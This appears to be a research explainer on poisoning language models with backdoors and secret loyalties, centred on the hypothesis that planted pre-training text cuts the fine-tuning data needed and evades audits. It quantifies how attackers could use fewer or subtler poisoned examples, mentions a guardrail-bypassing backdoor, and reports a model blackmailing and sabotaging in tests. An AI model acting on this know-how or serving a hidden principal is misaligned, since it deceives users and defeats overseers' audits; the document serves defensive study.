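# How pre-training data shapes the amount of fine-tuning data needed for hidden behaviours in language models

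## What is a hidden behaviour, and at which stages of training can one be planted?

A hidden behaviour is something a language model has learned to do that does not show in ordinary use. The model answers questions, writes code and refuses dangerous requests like any other until a condition that someone chose in advance is met, and then it behaves differently. Hidden behaviours include backdoors, which respond to a particular feature of the input, and secret loyalties, which make a model favour the interests of one person or organisation. Either can enter through the training data. A modern model learns from several datasets in turn. According to the priming hypothesis, put forward in early 2026, concepts from the earliest dataset make a hidden behaviour easier to add later and less noticeable once added.

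*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example, using small models trained on questions about capital cities in which the user also guesses the answer. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, a normal model answers Lima. The tampered models also answer Lima, unless the message begins with a certain short phrase, in which case they agree that the capital is Quito. A harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appears, has the same structure.

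### The stages of training

Every stage of training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The stages differ in the kind and amount of data they use. Many developers publish little about either, so the clearest figures come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data for every stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026) does much the same for six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The sizes below are mostly in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

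| Stage | What the model learns from | Olmo 3 | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | General text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected documents, some dialogue | 100 billion tokens | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with desired answers | About 2.3 million examples | 330 billion tokens |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 pairs | None |
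| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, with scores | About 100,000 prompts | 5,600, 7,500 and 15,000 tasks for three of five specialist versions |

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and gets most of its knowledge. This is also the easiest stage for outsiders to influence. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that the text comes from the public web, and that earlier work found it practical for an attacker to alter parts of it. The web is no longer the only source. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon corpus are machine-written, so whoever controls the models that write such text also has some influence.

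Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning, in which specialised material is mixed with part of the general corpus. Developers select this material more carefully, so a stray web page has less chance of planting a hidden behaviour, and the people who select the material have more. Both open projects also used the stage to prepare the model for later training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, and the K2 Team added records of models carrying out tasks with tools. A model can therefore be trained on its first example dialogues well before developers start turning it into an assistant. A related method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model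 on machine-written documents about a fact, a rule or a character so that it learns the content as knowledge.

Post-training is everything after that. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate desired answers to given prompts. For Olmo 3, many of the prompts came from public collections, including conversations between ordinary users and a chatbot. Models from other developers, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. A fair number of people outside the Allen Institute therefore helped shape the data. Souly and colleagues add that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning examples and that an adversary might infiltrate them, though they caution that this route has been studied less than attacks through web data.

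Preference training shows the model two answers to one prompt and pushes it towards the better one. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. When people compare the answers, they also influence the training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or the grader, because there are no ready-made answers to alter. The K2 Team obtained some of its reasoning tasks from outside vendors and used another developer's model, GPT-OSS-120B, as a judge.

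This order is a convention, and some models depart from it. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning, two others in the family had no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning sets also vary in size, and some are large. The 330 billion tokens in the table are more than three times the size of Olmo 3's main midtraining set, though only about 2% of the same K2-Horizon model's pre-training data. A hundred poisoned examples would therefore be a noticeable share of some fine-tuning sets but a negligible share of others.

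Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists as possible attackers an external actor such as a foreign power with skilled hackers, an employee of the AI company, and a misaligned AI system. An employee with the right access could reach any stage of training, while someone who can only publish web pages can mostly reach only the early ones.

### From backdoor to secret loyalty

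Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to plant an unwanted behaviour. We can measure its size by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or by the poison fraction, which is their share of the training set. If somebody slips 100 of the Quito conversations into a fine-tuning set of 10,000, the count is 100 and the fraction is 1%. In a large training set, the fraction can be very small even when the count is in the hundreds. For example, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pre-training with 250 documents, a minute fraction of the corpus.

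A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The behaviour that the trigger sets off is usually called the payload. In the Peru example, the trigger is the opening phrase and the payload is agreement with the user's mistake. A trigger can also be a topic or a date.

A secret loyalty is a hidden behaviour that serves a specific actor, called the principal, which could be a government, a company or a single executive. Under the definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, somebody has intentionally caused the model to advance the principal's interests, and the operators, auditors and users do not know.

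*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places backdoors and loyalties on one scale, from rigid to open-ended. The Peru model is at the rigid end because it has a fixed trigger and a fixed response. What the paper calls a narrow secret loyalty falls in between. For example, a model might agree with a user's mistake whenever the mistake flatters a certain soft-drink company. The model has to recognise a kind of situation rather than a set phrase, but its response is still fixed in advance. (The paper's own models favour a politician and encourage users towards extreme acts.) At the open end, the model has the general goal of helping the soft-drink company. It identifies opportunities itself and chooses whether to praise the drink, leave out a bad review or do nothing because someone may be checking.

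*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that who decides on the action changes along the scale. With a backdoor, the attacker fixes the action during training, whereas with a full loyalty the attacker supplies only a goal and the model chooses the action. A fully loyal model therefore needs some representation of who the principal is and what would benefit them, which the Peru model does not need.

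A model that waits for a password and then serves its principal with full discretion does not fit on a single scale from narrow to broad. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore uses two dimensions, activation breadth (how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty) and action space breadth (how freely the model can choose what to do). The password case is narrow in activation and broad in action. It is not yet known whether anyone can build the broad kinds with present methods.

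### How researchers measure a planted behaviour

Suppose an evaluator asks the Peru model the same 200 questions about capitals three times, and each question includes a wrong answer suggested by the user.

In one run, every message opens with the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of these messages on which the behaviour appears, so if the model endorses the wrong city on 190 of 200 messages, the rate is 95%. A high rate alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, because a model that always agreed with its users would score 100%.

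In another run, the evaluator leaves the trigger out. Clean accuracy is the share of these prompts on which the model behaves as it should. Researchers count this in different ways, so clean accuracies from different studies are not always comparable. Khilar counts correct answers, and the models in question scored about 88%. Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor made a model switch from English to German, count the outputs in which the switch does not happen. If the Peru model answered "Caracas" to a user who had suggested Quito, the answer would be a failure by Khilar's measure but a success by one like Souly and colleagues', because the model did not give in to the user.

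In the last run, the evaluator uses a phrase that resembles the trigger, perhaps by sharing one of its words. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of these prompts on which the hidden behaviour does not appear. If the model wrongly agrees on 4 of the 200 prompts, its near-trigger accuracy is 98%. A low figure would mean that the model had learned a broader rule than its maker intended, such as "agree whenever the message opens oddly", which would make users more likely to trigger the behaviour by accident.

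Loyalties need slightly different measures because they have no fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger report an activation rate, which corresponds to the attack success rate, and two kinds of selectivity. Activation selectivity is the share of conversations without the right condition in which the model stays neutral. Principal selectivity is the same share for conversations where the condition holds but the beneficiary is somebody else. For the soft-drink model, these would be conversations with mistakes that flatter a rival brand.

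### Knowing, being able and tending

Knowledge of a behaviour, the ability to perform it and the tendency to perform it are different properties of a model. A model with the knowledge can explain that some assistants flatter people by agreeing with their mistakes. A model with the ability answers "Quito" if a user asks it to play a flatterer. A model with the tendency behaves this way without being asked. An ordinary chatbot already has the knowledge and the ability. In the Peru case, poisoning adds a tendency that appears only after the trigger.

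Having a model try the same task many times can partly separate what it can do from what it usually does. During reinforcement learning on office tasks, the K2 Team had its model try each task 32 times. Early on, an average of 73.3% of attempts succeeded, but the model succeeded at least once on 90.7% of tasks. By the end, the figures were 89.3% and 98.1%. The gap had narrowed from 17.4 points to 8.8, and the team concludes that most of the gain came from the model learning to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. However, 32 attempts will usually miss something a model does once in ten thousand.

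*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures, in bytes, how much must be added to a model before it performs a task well. The measure, written C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that brings model θ to score δ on task T. Such a program might contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. After pre-training alone, strong performance often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training, less than a kilobyte could be enough. These figures are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, and the tasks tested only ordinary skills (mathematics, translation and instruction following). The idea still applies to hidden behaviours, because poisoned fine-tuning data is also something an outsider adds to bring a behaviour out. The priming hypothesis amounts to a claim that pre-training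 can reduce the amount needed.

The hypothesis does not require pre-training to create the tendency. A thousand web pages about flattering assistants would add to a model's knowledge but might not change its answers about Peru. If the model then needed only 50 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, instead of the 500 it would have needed without those pages, the hypothesis would still be correct.

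### Audits and model organisms

A data audit searches a training set for poisoned examples. In Lamerton and Roger's version, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training mix and rated how worrying each one looked from 1 to 5. An auditor of the capital-city data would come across an assistant agreeing that Quito is the capital of Peru. The auditor could dismiss one such conversation as a mistake, but would have more reason to suspect poisoning after finding thirty that all open with the same phrase. Only someone who has the training data can audit it, which excludes most people who download a model. An auditor who has only the fine-tuning set cannot check the data used in earlier training.

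A model audit starts from the trained model and searches for the behaviour. Black-box auditors use only the model's outputs. They question the model, write the opening of its answer and see how it continues, or have another AI system hold long conversations with it. Backdoors are hard to find this way because auditors have to guess the trigger. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which makes about 2.4 billion possible two-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer. White-box auditors can also use the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted base model, without ever running the suspect model.

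How much the auditor knows beforehand matters as much as the method, so a detection rate is hard to interpret unless that knowledge is reported with it. Lamerton and Roger tested five levels of prior knowledge, from an auditor who knows only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knows both the principal and the activating condition.

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. They call these model organisms, after the flies and mice used in laboratory biology. Khilar's capital-city models and the loyal models that Lamerton and Roger trained can serve as examples. Researchers can count how often an audit misses the known flaw, and they can count false alarms by running the same audit on a copy that was not given the flaw. However, a model organism contains only a flaw its makers knew how to build. An attacker may use a different method,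 and the loyalties built so far are all narrow.

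## Why might pre-training make later poisoning cheaper and harder to notice?

Joe Kwon proposed the priming hypothesis in a post about secret loyalties on 23 February 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of discussion of AI safety. Poisoned web pages can teach a model who a principal is and how loyal agents behave, but Kwon accepted that this knowledge does not make the model loyal, which is a reason to doubt that such pages could produce a secret loyalty. He wanted to know what the same pages might do if somebody also poisoned the fine-tuning data later.

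### The argument step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a model to favour a soft-drink company in secret. Kwon's argument then has four steps:

1. Pre-training supplies the concepts. The model learns what the company sells, who its rivals are and what would help it. It also learns how people behave when they secretly work for someone.
2. Fine-tuning examples can point to concepts that the model already has. Without them, the examples would have to establish the company, its interests and the loyal behaviour, and connect all three.
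3. Fewer examples are therefore enough, and each can be less explicit.
4. Someone who audits the fine-tuning data therefore finds less.

Few people would dispute the first step. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer some support for the second in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic. They point out that tools for picking out concepts in a pre-trained model's activations usually still work after post-training, so later training seems to reuse much of what is already there. They also cite an experiment on internal features that were active when people in the training text were being sycophantic or secretive. When researchers injected those features into the model's activations, the assistant became sycophantic or secretive too. Neither finding measures how many fine-tuning examples this reuse saves.

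The last two steps contain separate claims, that an attack needs fewer poisoned examples and that it is harder to detect, and one could be true without the other. Suppose an auditor reads 100 random conversations from a fine-tuning set of 10,000. If 24 of the 10,000 are poisoned, the auditor has about a 21% chance of reading at least one. If 10 are poisoned, the chance is about 10%. An attack that needs fewer examples is therefore easier to hide from an auditor who only takes samples, even if each example is as blatant as before. An auditor who reads everything would still catch it. To get past that auditor, the attacker needs examples that are less explicit, and may then need as many as before, because a vague example usually teaches less than a clear one.

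Both claims apply only to the fine-tuning data. Planting the web pages still takes resources, and an auditor might find those pages instead. Kwon also worries that poisoned pre-training could weaken safety classifiers built on the same base model.

Kwon said the hypothesis could be tested by poisoning models trained with and without the earlier documents, then comparing how much fine-tuning data each needs and how easily audits flag that data. Three months later, he and nine co-authors published *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which warns that an attack split across stages may look innocuous at each one. The agenda still lists priming as a route whose practicality researchers need to investigate.

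### From knowing to doing

Kwon's argument depends only on pre-training adding knowledge. He leaves open whether vivid, consistent descriptions of a behaviour, repeated often enough, could also make a model somewhat readier to behave that way.

Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model never saw Pangolin hold a conversation in German, but it responded in German when told to respond as Pangolin. It had learned about the character from the statements, and a short instruction was enough to make it act as that character. Kwon expects a small amount of fine-tuning to have a similar effect, though a loyalty that has to work across many situations is much more demanding than a choice of language.

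In an earlier post, Kwon argued that a general loyalty probably takes more training data than a simple backdoor. A reader strongly disagreed, arguing that base models have already read about many advertisers, propagandists and half-hearted employees who hide an agenda, so it should take only a little training to attach that pattern to a cue. Kwon replied that a model may know all this and still need many examples before it pursues somebody's interests as a goal in unfamiliar situations. Neither had an experiment that measured the difference.

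If the reader is right, an attacker may not need to plant documents for a well-known principal. Kwon agrees that models already learn from the web who the major governments and largest companies are. For these principals, the hypothesis would mean that ordinary pre-training has already reduced the amount of fine-tuning data an attack needs, and a search for poisoned web pages would find nothing because the attacker didn't need any.

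Planting could matter more for a principal that models know little about, such as a small regional drinks maker. Kwon also thinks planted text could add what ordinary text lacks even for a famous principal, for example a detailed fictional character whose loyalties match the ones the attacker wants. Fine-tuning might then bring out that character through fragments that each look harmless. Researchers can study the effect of ordinary knowledge by comparing familiar principals with unfamiliar ones, but to study the effect of planting they need to add documents to one model's training and leave them out of another's.

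### A Bayesian illustration

A small illustrative calculation makes the argument more exact, though real training differs from it in ways described below. Suppose there are two possible descriptions of the assistant that a model is learning to imitate: it is ordinary, or it is secretly loyal to the soft-drink company. After pre-training, the loyal description has some prior probability, and each fine-tuning example is evidence for one description or the other.

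The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the example if the assistant is loyal divided by its probability if the assistant is ordinary. If a loyal assistant would recommend the company's lemonade in 40% of picnic conversations and an ordinary one in 20%, a conversation with that recommendation has a ratio of 2. Each such example doubles the odds of loyalty. The number of examples needed to reach some target is therefore

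examples needed = log(target odds / prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio per example),

rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the target is a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the prior probability is one in a million, the odds have to grow by a factor of about nine million. That takes 24 doublings, so the attacker needs 24 examples. If the prior is one in a hundred, the odds have to grow by a factor of 891, which takes 10 examples. The table gives the results for other values.

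| Prior probability of loyalty | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 7 examples | 24 | 88 | No number is enough |
| One in 10,000 | 5 examples | 17 | 63 | No number is enough |
| One in 100 | 3 examples | 10 | 38 | No number is enough |

A higher prior reduces the number of examples the attacker needs, but by less than one might expect. Raising the prior ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, cuts that number by a little under 60%. To cut it by 90%, pre-training would have to raise the prior to about 64%. The model would then favour the company more often than not before any fine-tuning, which goes far beyond the knowledge Kwon assumes.

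It is easier to greatly reduce the number of examples needed if pre-training makes each one more informative. Suppose the company is known only for ginger drinks. An assistant that keeps praising ginger then hints at the company, but only to a model that has read about it. For any other model, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If background knowledge raised the ratio from 1.2 to 2 and left the prior at one in a million, the attacker would need 24 examples instead of 88.

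At a ratio of 1, the examples fit both descriptions equally well, so they never change the odds. The formula breaks down because the logarithm of 1 is zero. After a thousand examples, a prior of 1% is still 1% and a prior of 95% is still 95%, so whatever the model learned earlier decides the outcome. Something similar can happen in practice. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

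Suppose an auditor also starts at one in a million and weighs the examples exactly as the model does. Twenty-four examples with a ratio of 2 would raise the auditor's suspicion to 94%, but ten would leave it at 0.1%. Ten are enough for the attacker if the model is primed, because the rest of the evidence is in the pre-training data, which this auditor has not checked. An auditor who had never heard of the ginger drinks could read every example without noticing anything odd.

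An attacker could also keep the number of examples at 24 and make them milder. With a starting point of one in a hundred, a ratio of about 1.33 would be enough. The same head start therefore lets the attacker either use fewer examples or make them less conspicuous, and an experiment that measures only one of these could miss part of the effect.

### Where real training departs from the illustration

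*The Persona Selection Model* also treats training examples as evidence. In its account, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the assistant, and post-training then gives more weight to the versions that would have produced the training answers. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. They also say that models learn some new things in post-training, such as the exact format for calling a developer's software tools, which no character in the pre-training text would have known. Real training examples can therefore teach a behaviour from nothing, even though the Bayesian formula rules out any behaviour with a prior of zero.

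Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a related formula on small models. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. The Stanford team trained models of about 8 to 114 million parameters on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources. They then fitted the formula, which contains a prior for each source and a probability for each example. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be when each source supplies the same amount of text.

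Next, the team fine-tuned the models on one source only. A small amount of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of each source mostly intact, while larger amounts changed the knowledge too. The priors shifted abruptly once the fine-tuning passed a threshold. The probability of loyalty in the simple illustration rises in a similar way. Starting from one in a million with a ratio of 2, it reaches only 6% after 16 examples, but 51% after 20 and 94% after 24. An experimenter who tried just 10 and 16 examples could easily conclude that the poisoning did not work.

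These results don't show that language models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues' formula was the best of four at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%, but after fine-tuning an ordinary logistic curve fitted slightly better. The threshold also rose with model size, so larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors moved, and the illustration doesn't include model size.

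The formula also treats every example as a separate piece of evidence and ignores the order of the examples. In practice, a model learns less from twenty near-copies of one conversation than from twenty different ones, and the effect of each example depends on how often the model sees it and how large the weight updates are. The order can matter too, since later training may undo earlier training.

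A backdoored model and a normal one behave alike when the trigger is absent, so clean examples without the trigger have a ratio near 1 and do not count against the backdoor. But a clean example counts slightly against a broad loyalty whenever the assistant passes up a good chance to praise the lemonade, and an ordinary fine-tuning set could contain thousands of such examples. This is one reason to expect, as Kwon does, that broad loyalties need more poisoned data than backdoors.

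### Measuring pre-training in units of fine-tuning data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured how much fine-tuning data pre-training can replace. They trained some models only on Python code and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each model pre-trained on text, they calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well without that pre-training. They called this amount the effective data transferred.

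In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python after pre-training on text. The pre-training helped about as much as adding roughly a thousand times that amount of Python would have.

When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent vocabulary and position. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

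| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half ordinary text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Because α is well below 1, ten times as much fine-tuning data increases the effective data transferred from ordinary text by a factor of only about 1.5. Pre-training therefore helps most, relative to the size of the fine-tuning set, when that set is very small. Poisoned sets are usually small, so this would favour an attacker if the same pattern held for hidden behaviours.

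The comparison between the two rows comes closest to testing the priming hypothesis, because the pre-training material changes while the target stays the same. By the fitted formula, adding code in other languages multiplied the effective data transferred by about 11 at the smallest amounts of fine-tuning data, and by about 4 at 300,000 characters. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger gain. Related material did reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, but the code made up half of the pre-training data, and no attacker could replace half of a modern corpus.

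A side experiment used a much smaller addition, Python equal to 0.3% of the ordinary text, to check whether stray Python already in that text explained the team's results. This raised the effective amount of Python 4.5-fold. So a small share of pre-training data can have a large effect when it consists of the target material itself. A planted document that only describes a loyal assistant is further from the target and might transfer much less.

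Researchers could use the same measure for a hidden behaviour. In the earlier example, where web pages about flattering assistants cut the poisoned examples needed from 500 to 50, the pages replace 450 examples and multiply the effective fine-tuning data by 10. The baseline has to be a model with ordinary pre-training, whereas Hernandez and colleagues used models with no pre-training. With their baseline, a researcher would attribute everything the model had learned about language to the planted pages.

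The fitted numbers do not apply to backdoors. The team measured how well models predict Python on average, and a backdoor can have almost no effect on that average. They tested only one target and did not study supervised question-and-answer training or reinforcement learning. The formula also stopped fitting once fine-tuning data was no longer scarce. Small models with plenty of Python data did worse with pre-training than without it, an effect the team called ossification. They suggested that what a model learns in pre-training can become counterproductive if learned too strongly. Planted text could conceivably backfire in a similar way, for instance by firmly teaching the model that loyal agents are villains whom a helpful assistant would never imitate.

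The formula has no term for the amount of pre-training, which an attacker would change by adding documents. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes the number of pre-training steps in the law alongside the number of fine-tuning examples. Letting the steps go to infinity gives the "transfer gap", roughly the most that pre-training could ever help with a given target. The study did not estimate an equivalent figure for hidden behaviours, which we could use to tell whether planted text could keep replacing poisoned examples or would soon stop helping.

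Findings on model size seem to conflict. In Hernandez and colleagues' formula, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much out of the same pre-training and fine-tuning data, which suggests that larger models would take less data to poison. Arora and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning before they favoured one source. The two results may be compatible, since the first is about learning something new and the second is about choosing between things the model already knows. A hidden behaviour could involve both.

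### Can an attacker be precise enough?

Banerjee and Aarne, writing in *AI Integrity* in June 2026, doubt that poisoned pre-training data is a precise enough tool for this. They call it a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the poisoned text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it affects the model as intended. They accept that the method can produce basic backdoors. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that gave the model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor, letting users get around its safety guardrails. They think it is unclear whether the method could produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may need precise changes to behaviour.

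The objection is strongest against an attack that uses pre-training alone. Under the priming hypothesis, the web pages only have to convey a concept, and the fine-tuning data, which is easier to control, shapes the behaviour. But the attacker still can't be sure that the planted pages reached the model. In the Bayesian illustration, an attacker who expects a prior of one in a hundred prepares 10 examples. If a filter has removed the pages and the prior is still one in a million, those 10 examples raise the probability of loyalty to only about 0.1%, and the attack fails.

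Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker usually needs to be inside the company to poison post-training data. Someone in that position could skip the web pages and add more fine-tuning examples instead. Priming would be worth the trouble only if something limited how many they could add, such as a careful audit or control over only a small share of the data.

The two sides also disagree about where audits are weakest. Kwon finds it plausible that developers examine each pre-training document less closely because there are so many. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously, because they expect attacks through the public web and may underestimate the risk from their own employees. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, moving part of an attack into pre-training could make it easier to catch. Developers seldom publish how they vet either kind of data, so outsiders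 cannot easily tell which view is correct.

### Would examples of reasoning need less data?

Two days after his post on priming, Kwon suggested another way an attacker might need less fine-tuning data. Demonstrations pair a situation with a response, so a model may learn only how to respond to similar situations. That is enough for a backdoor with a fixed response, but a broad loyalty has to work in situations the attacker did not foresee.

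Many current models also learn from reasoning traces, which are written-out steps leading to an answer. A trace could show the model how to work out what would help the soft-drink company, and the model might then reason the same way about a shopping list or a school essay. In Kwon's view, the model already has the knowledge from pre-training, and the traces would connect it to behaviour with fewer examples. Supervised fine-tuning would work better here than reinforcement learning, because a clean model would hardly ever produce such reasoning on its own, leaving a grader little to reward.

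The best evidence so far comes from training meant to remove bad behaviour rather than plant it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At first the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting.

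The team then tried a different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios, a 28-fold reduction. The quality of the writing also mattered a great deal. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The presence of reasons alone therefore doesn't explain why the new dataset worked with less data.

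These datasets also differ from Kwon's proposal in that their reasons were explanations addressed to the user, and the team had switched off the model's separate reasoning before the answer. The training also strengthened values that Anthropic had already tried to give the model, whereas a secret loyalty would go against them. A model might also learn the wording of a trace without the method behind it. To test for this, Kwon suggests checking whether the model holds back when an action that resembles its training examples would harm the principal.

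Reasoning traces might make an attack both easier to carry out and easier to detect. Kwon concedes that a trace that openly weighs the interests of a hidden principal would look far more suspicious in an audit than an ordinary conversation about lemonade. The finished model might also write similar reasoning when it runs, and a monitor could read it. He adds that this protection depends on the monitor being trustworthy and on models continuing to reason in language people can read.

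## How can cost and detectability be compared fairly across training stages?

Kwon's proposed test compares how much fine-tuning data an attack needs with and without earlier documents. Researchers can measure this amount in several ways, and two sensible measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A fair comparison also needs a common definition of success and a control group of models that differs only in the documents it was trained on.

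### The dose-response curve

Suppose a researcher trains copies of the capital-city model with 0, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples, then plots the attack success rate against the poison count. The plot is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. It is often S-shaped, because the first few examples have almost no effect, then success climbs steeply and levels off. The half-success count is the number of poisoned examples at which the success rate reaches 50%. If the rate is 30% at 50 examples and 70% at 100, interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a half-success count of about 71.

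Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their curves, but they warn that many formulas fit the same points and that small changes in the data can lead to a different formula. It is therefore safer to interpolate between measured points than to extrapolate beyond them.

Some attacks never reach a 50% success rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that carry out tasks on a computer. With poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training data, one kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in their largest model, even though a prompt counted as a success if the behaviour appeared in any of 32 attempts. Under that rule, a backdoor that works on only 2% of single attempts could have a success rate of about 48%.

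Results also depend on when the models are tested. Hu and colleagues found low success rates immediately after pre-training, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rate for a different trigger was 92%. A fair comparison across stages therefore requires testing every model after all its training is complete.

A curve also holds only for a particular set of clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. The examples never worked on their own. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the name. Longer training does not explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone still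 produced no German. The team suggests that the clean examples let the model learn to associate German with the name rather than the task.

Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of clean data made little difference. This may be because their fine-tuning sets always contained as many harmful questions without the trigger as with it, so the model had examples of both from which to learn the difference. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models, but their result still justifies keeping the clean data fixed while varying the poisoned data.

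### Five ways to count the data

Poisoned data can be measured in five ways. Unique examples are the different items an attacker has to write. Exposures count an item each time the model trains on it, so 100 examples in four passes make 400 exposures. Tokens measure length. A gradient step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples, so several poisoned examples in one batch share a step. The poison fraction is the share of the training data that is poisoned.

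The table compares Souly and colleagues' attack on their 13-billion-parameter model with a hypothetical attack on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. The hypothetical attack uses 100 poisoned examples of 200 tokens each, and training makes four passes over the set in batches of 32.

| Unit | Pre-training attack | Fine-tuning attack | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique examples | 250 | 100 | Fine-tuning |
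| Exposures | 250 | 400 | Pre-training |
| Tokens, counting repeats | 420,000 | 80,000 | Fine-tuning |
| Gradient steps with poison | About 250 | About 340 | Pre-training |
| Poison fraction | 0.00016% of tokens | 1% of examples | Pre-training |

The best unit depends on the purpose. The number of unique examples is useful for measuring the work of an attacker, who has to write and place them, and of an auditor, who has to find them in the rest of the data. What the model learns depends more on exposures and steps. Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up a larger share of each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that putting the examples into fewer batches wastes some of them.

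Repeated exposures are hard to convert into an equivalent number of fresh examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates constant and found that models learned to reason better from fewer examples shown more often. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, reports that extra passes over the data did not reliably improve performance on the task and often made models worse at following instructions. On one task, a model's score for following instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

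In pre-training, the value of repetition depends on the text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that twelve passes over web text still gave better predictions than one, while twelve passes over code gave worse ones. None of these studies involved poisoned data. Until somebody measures how repeated examples compare with new ones in producing hidden behaviours, it is safest to report both the number of unique examples and the total number of exposures.

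### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

To run Kwon's test with the soft-drink example, researchers could invent a company that appears in no existing training data and train one group of models on documents about its business and the people who secretly serve it. They would train a control group on the same number of tokens about something unrelated. They would then fine-tune both groups identically, with 0, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 poisoned examples.

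*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Its models choose ships for trading runs in a fictional world, which prevents earlier knowledge from affecting the result. The team trained some models on documents about one way of choosing, and the controls on an equal amount of unrelated text. It also varied the amount of midtraining and the mix of fine-tuning examples together. However, the team was studying openly described motives, so it had no reason to hide the examples or audit the data.

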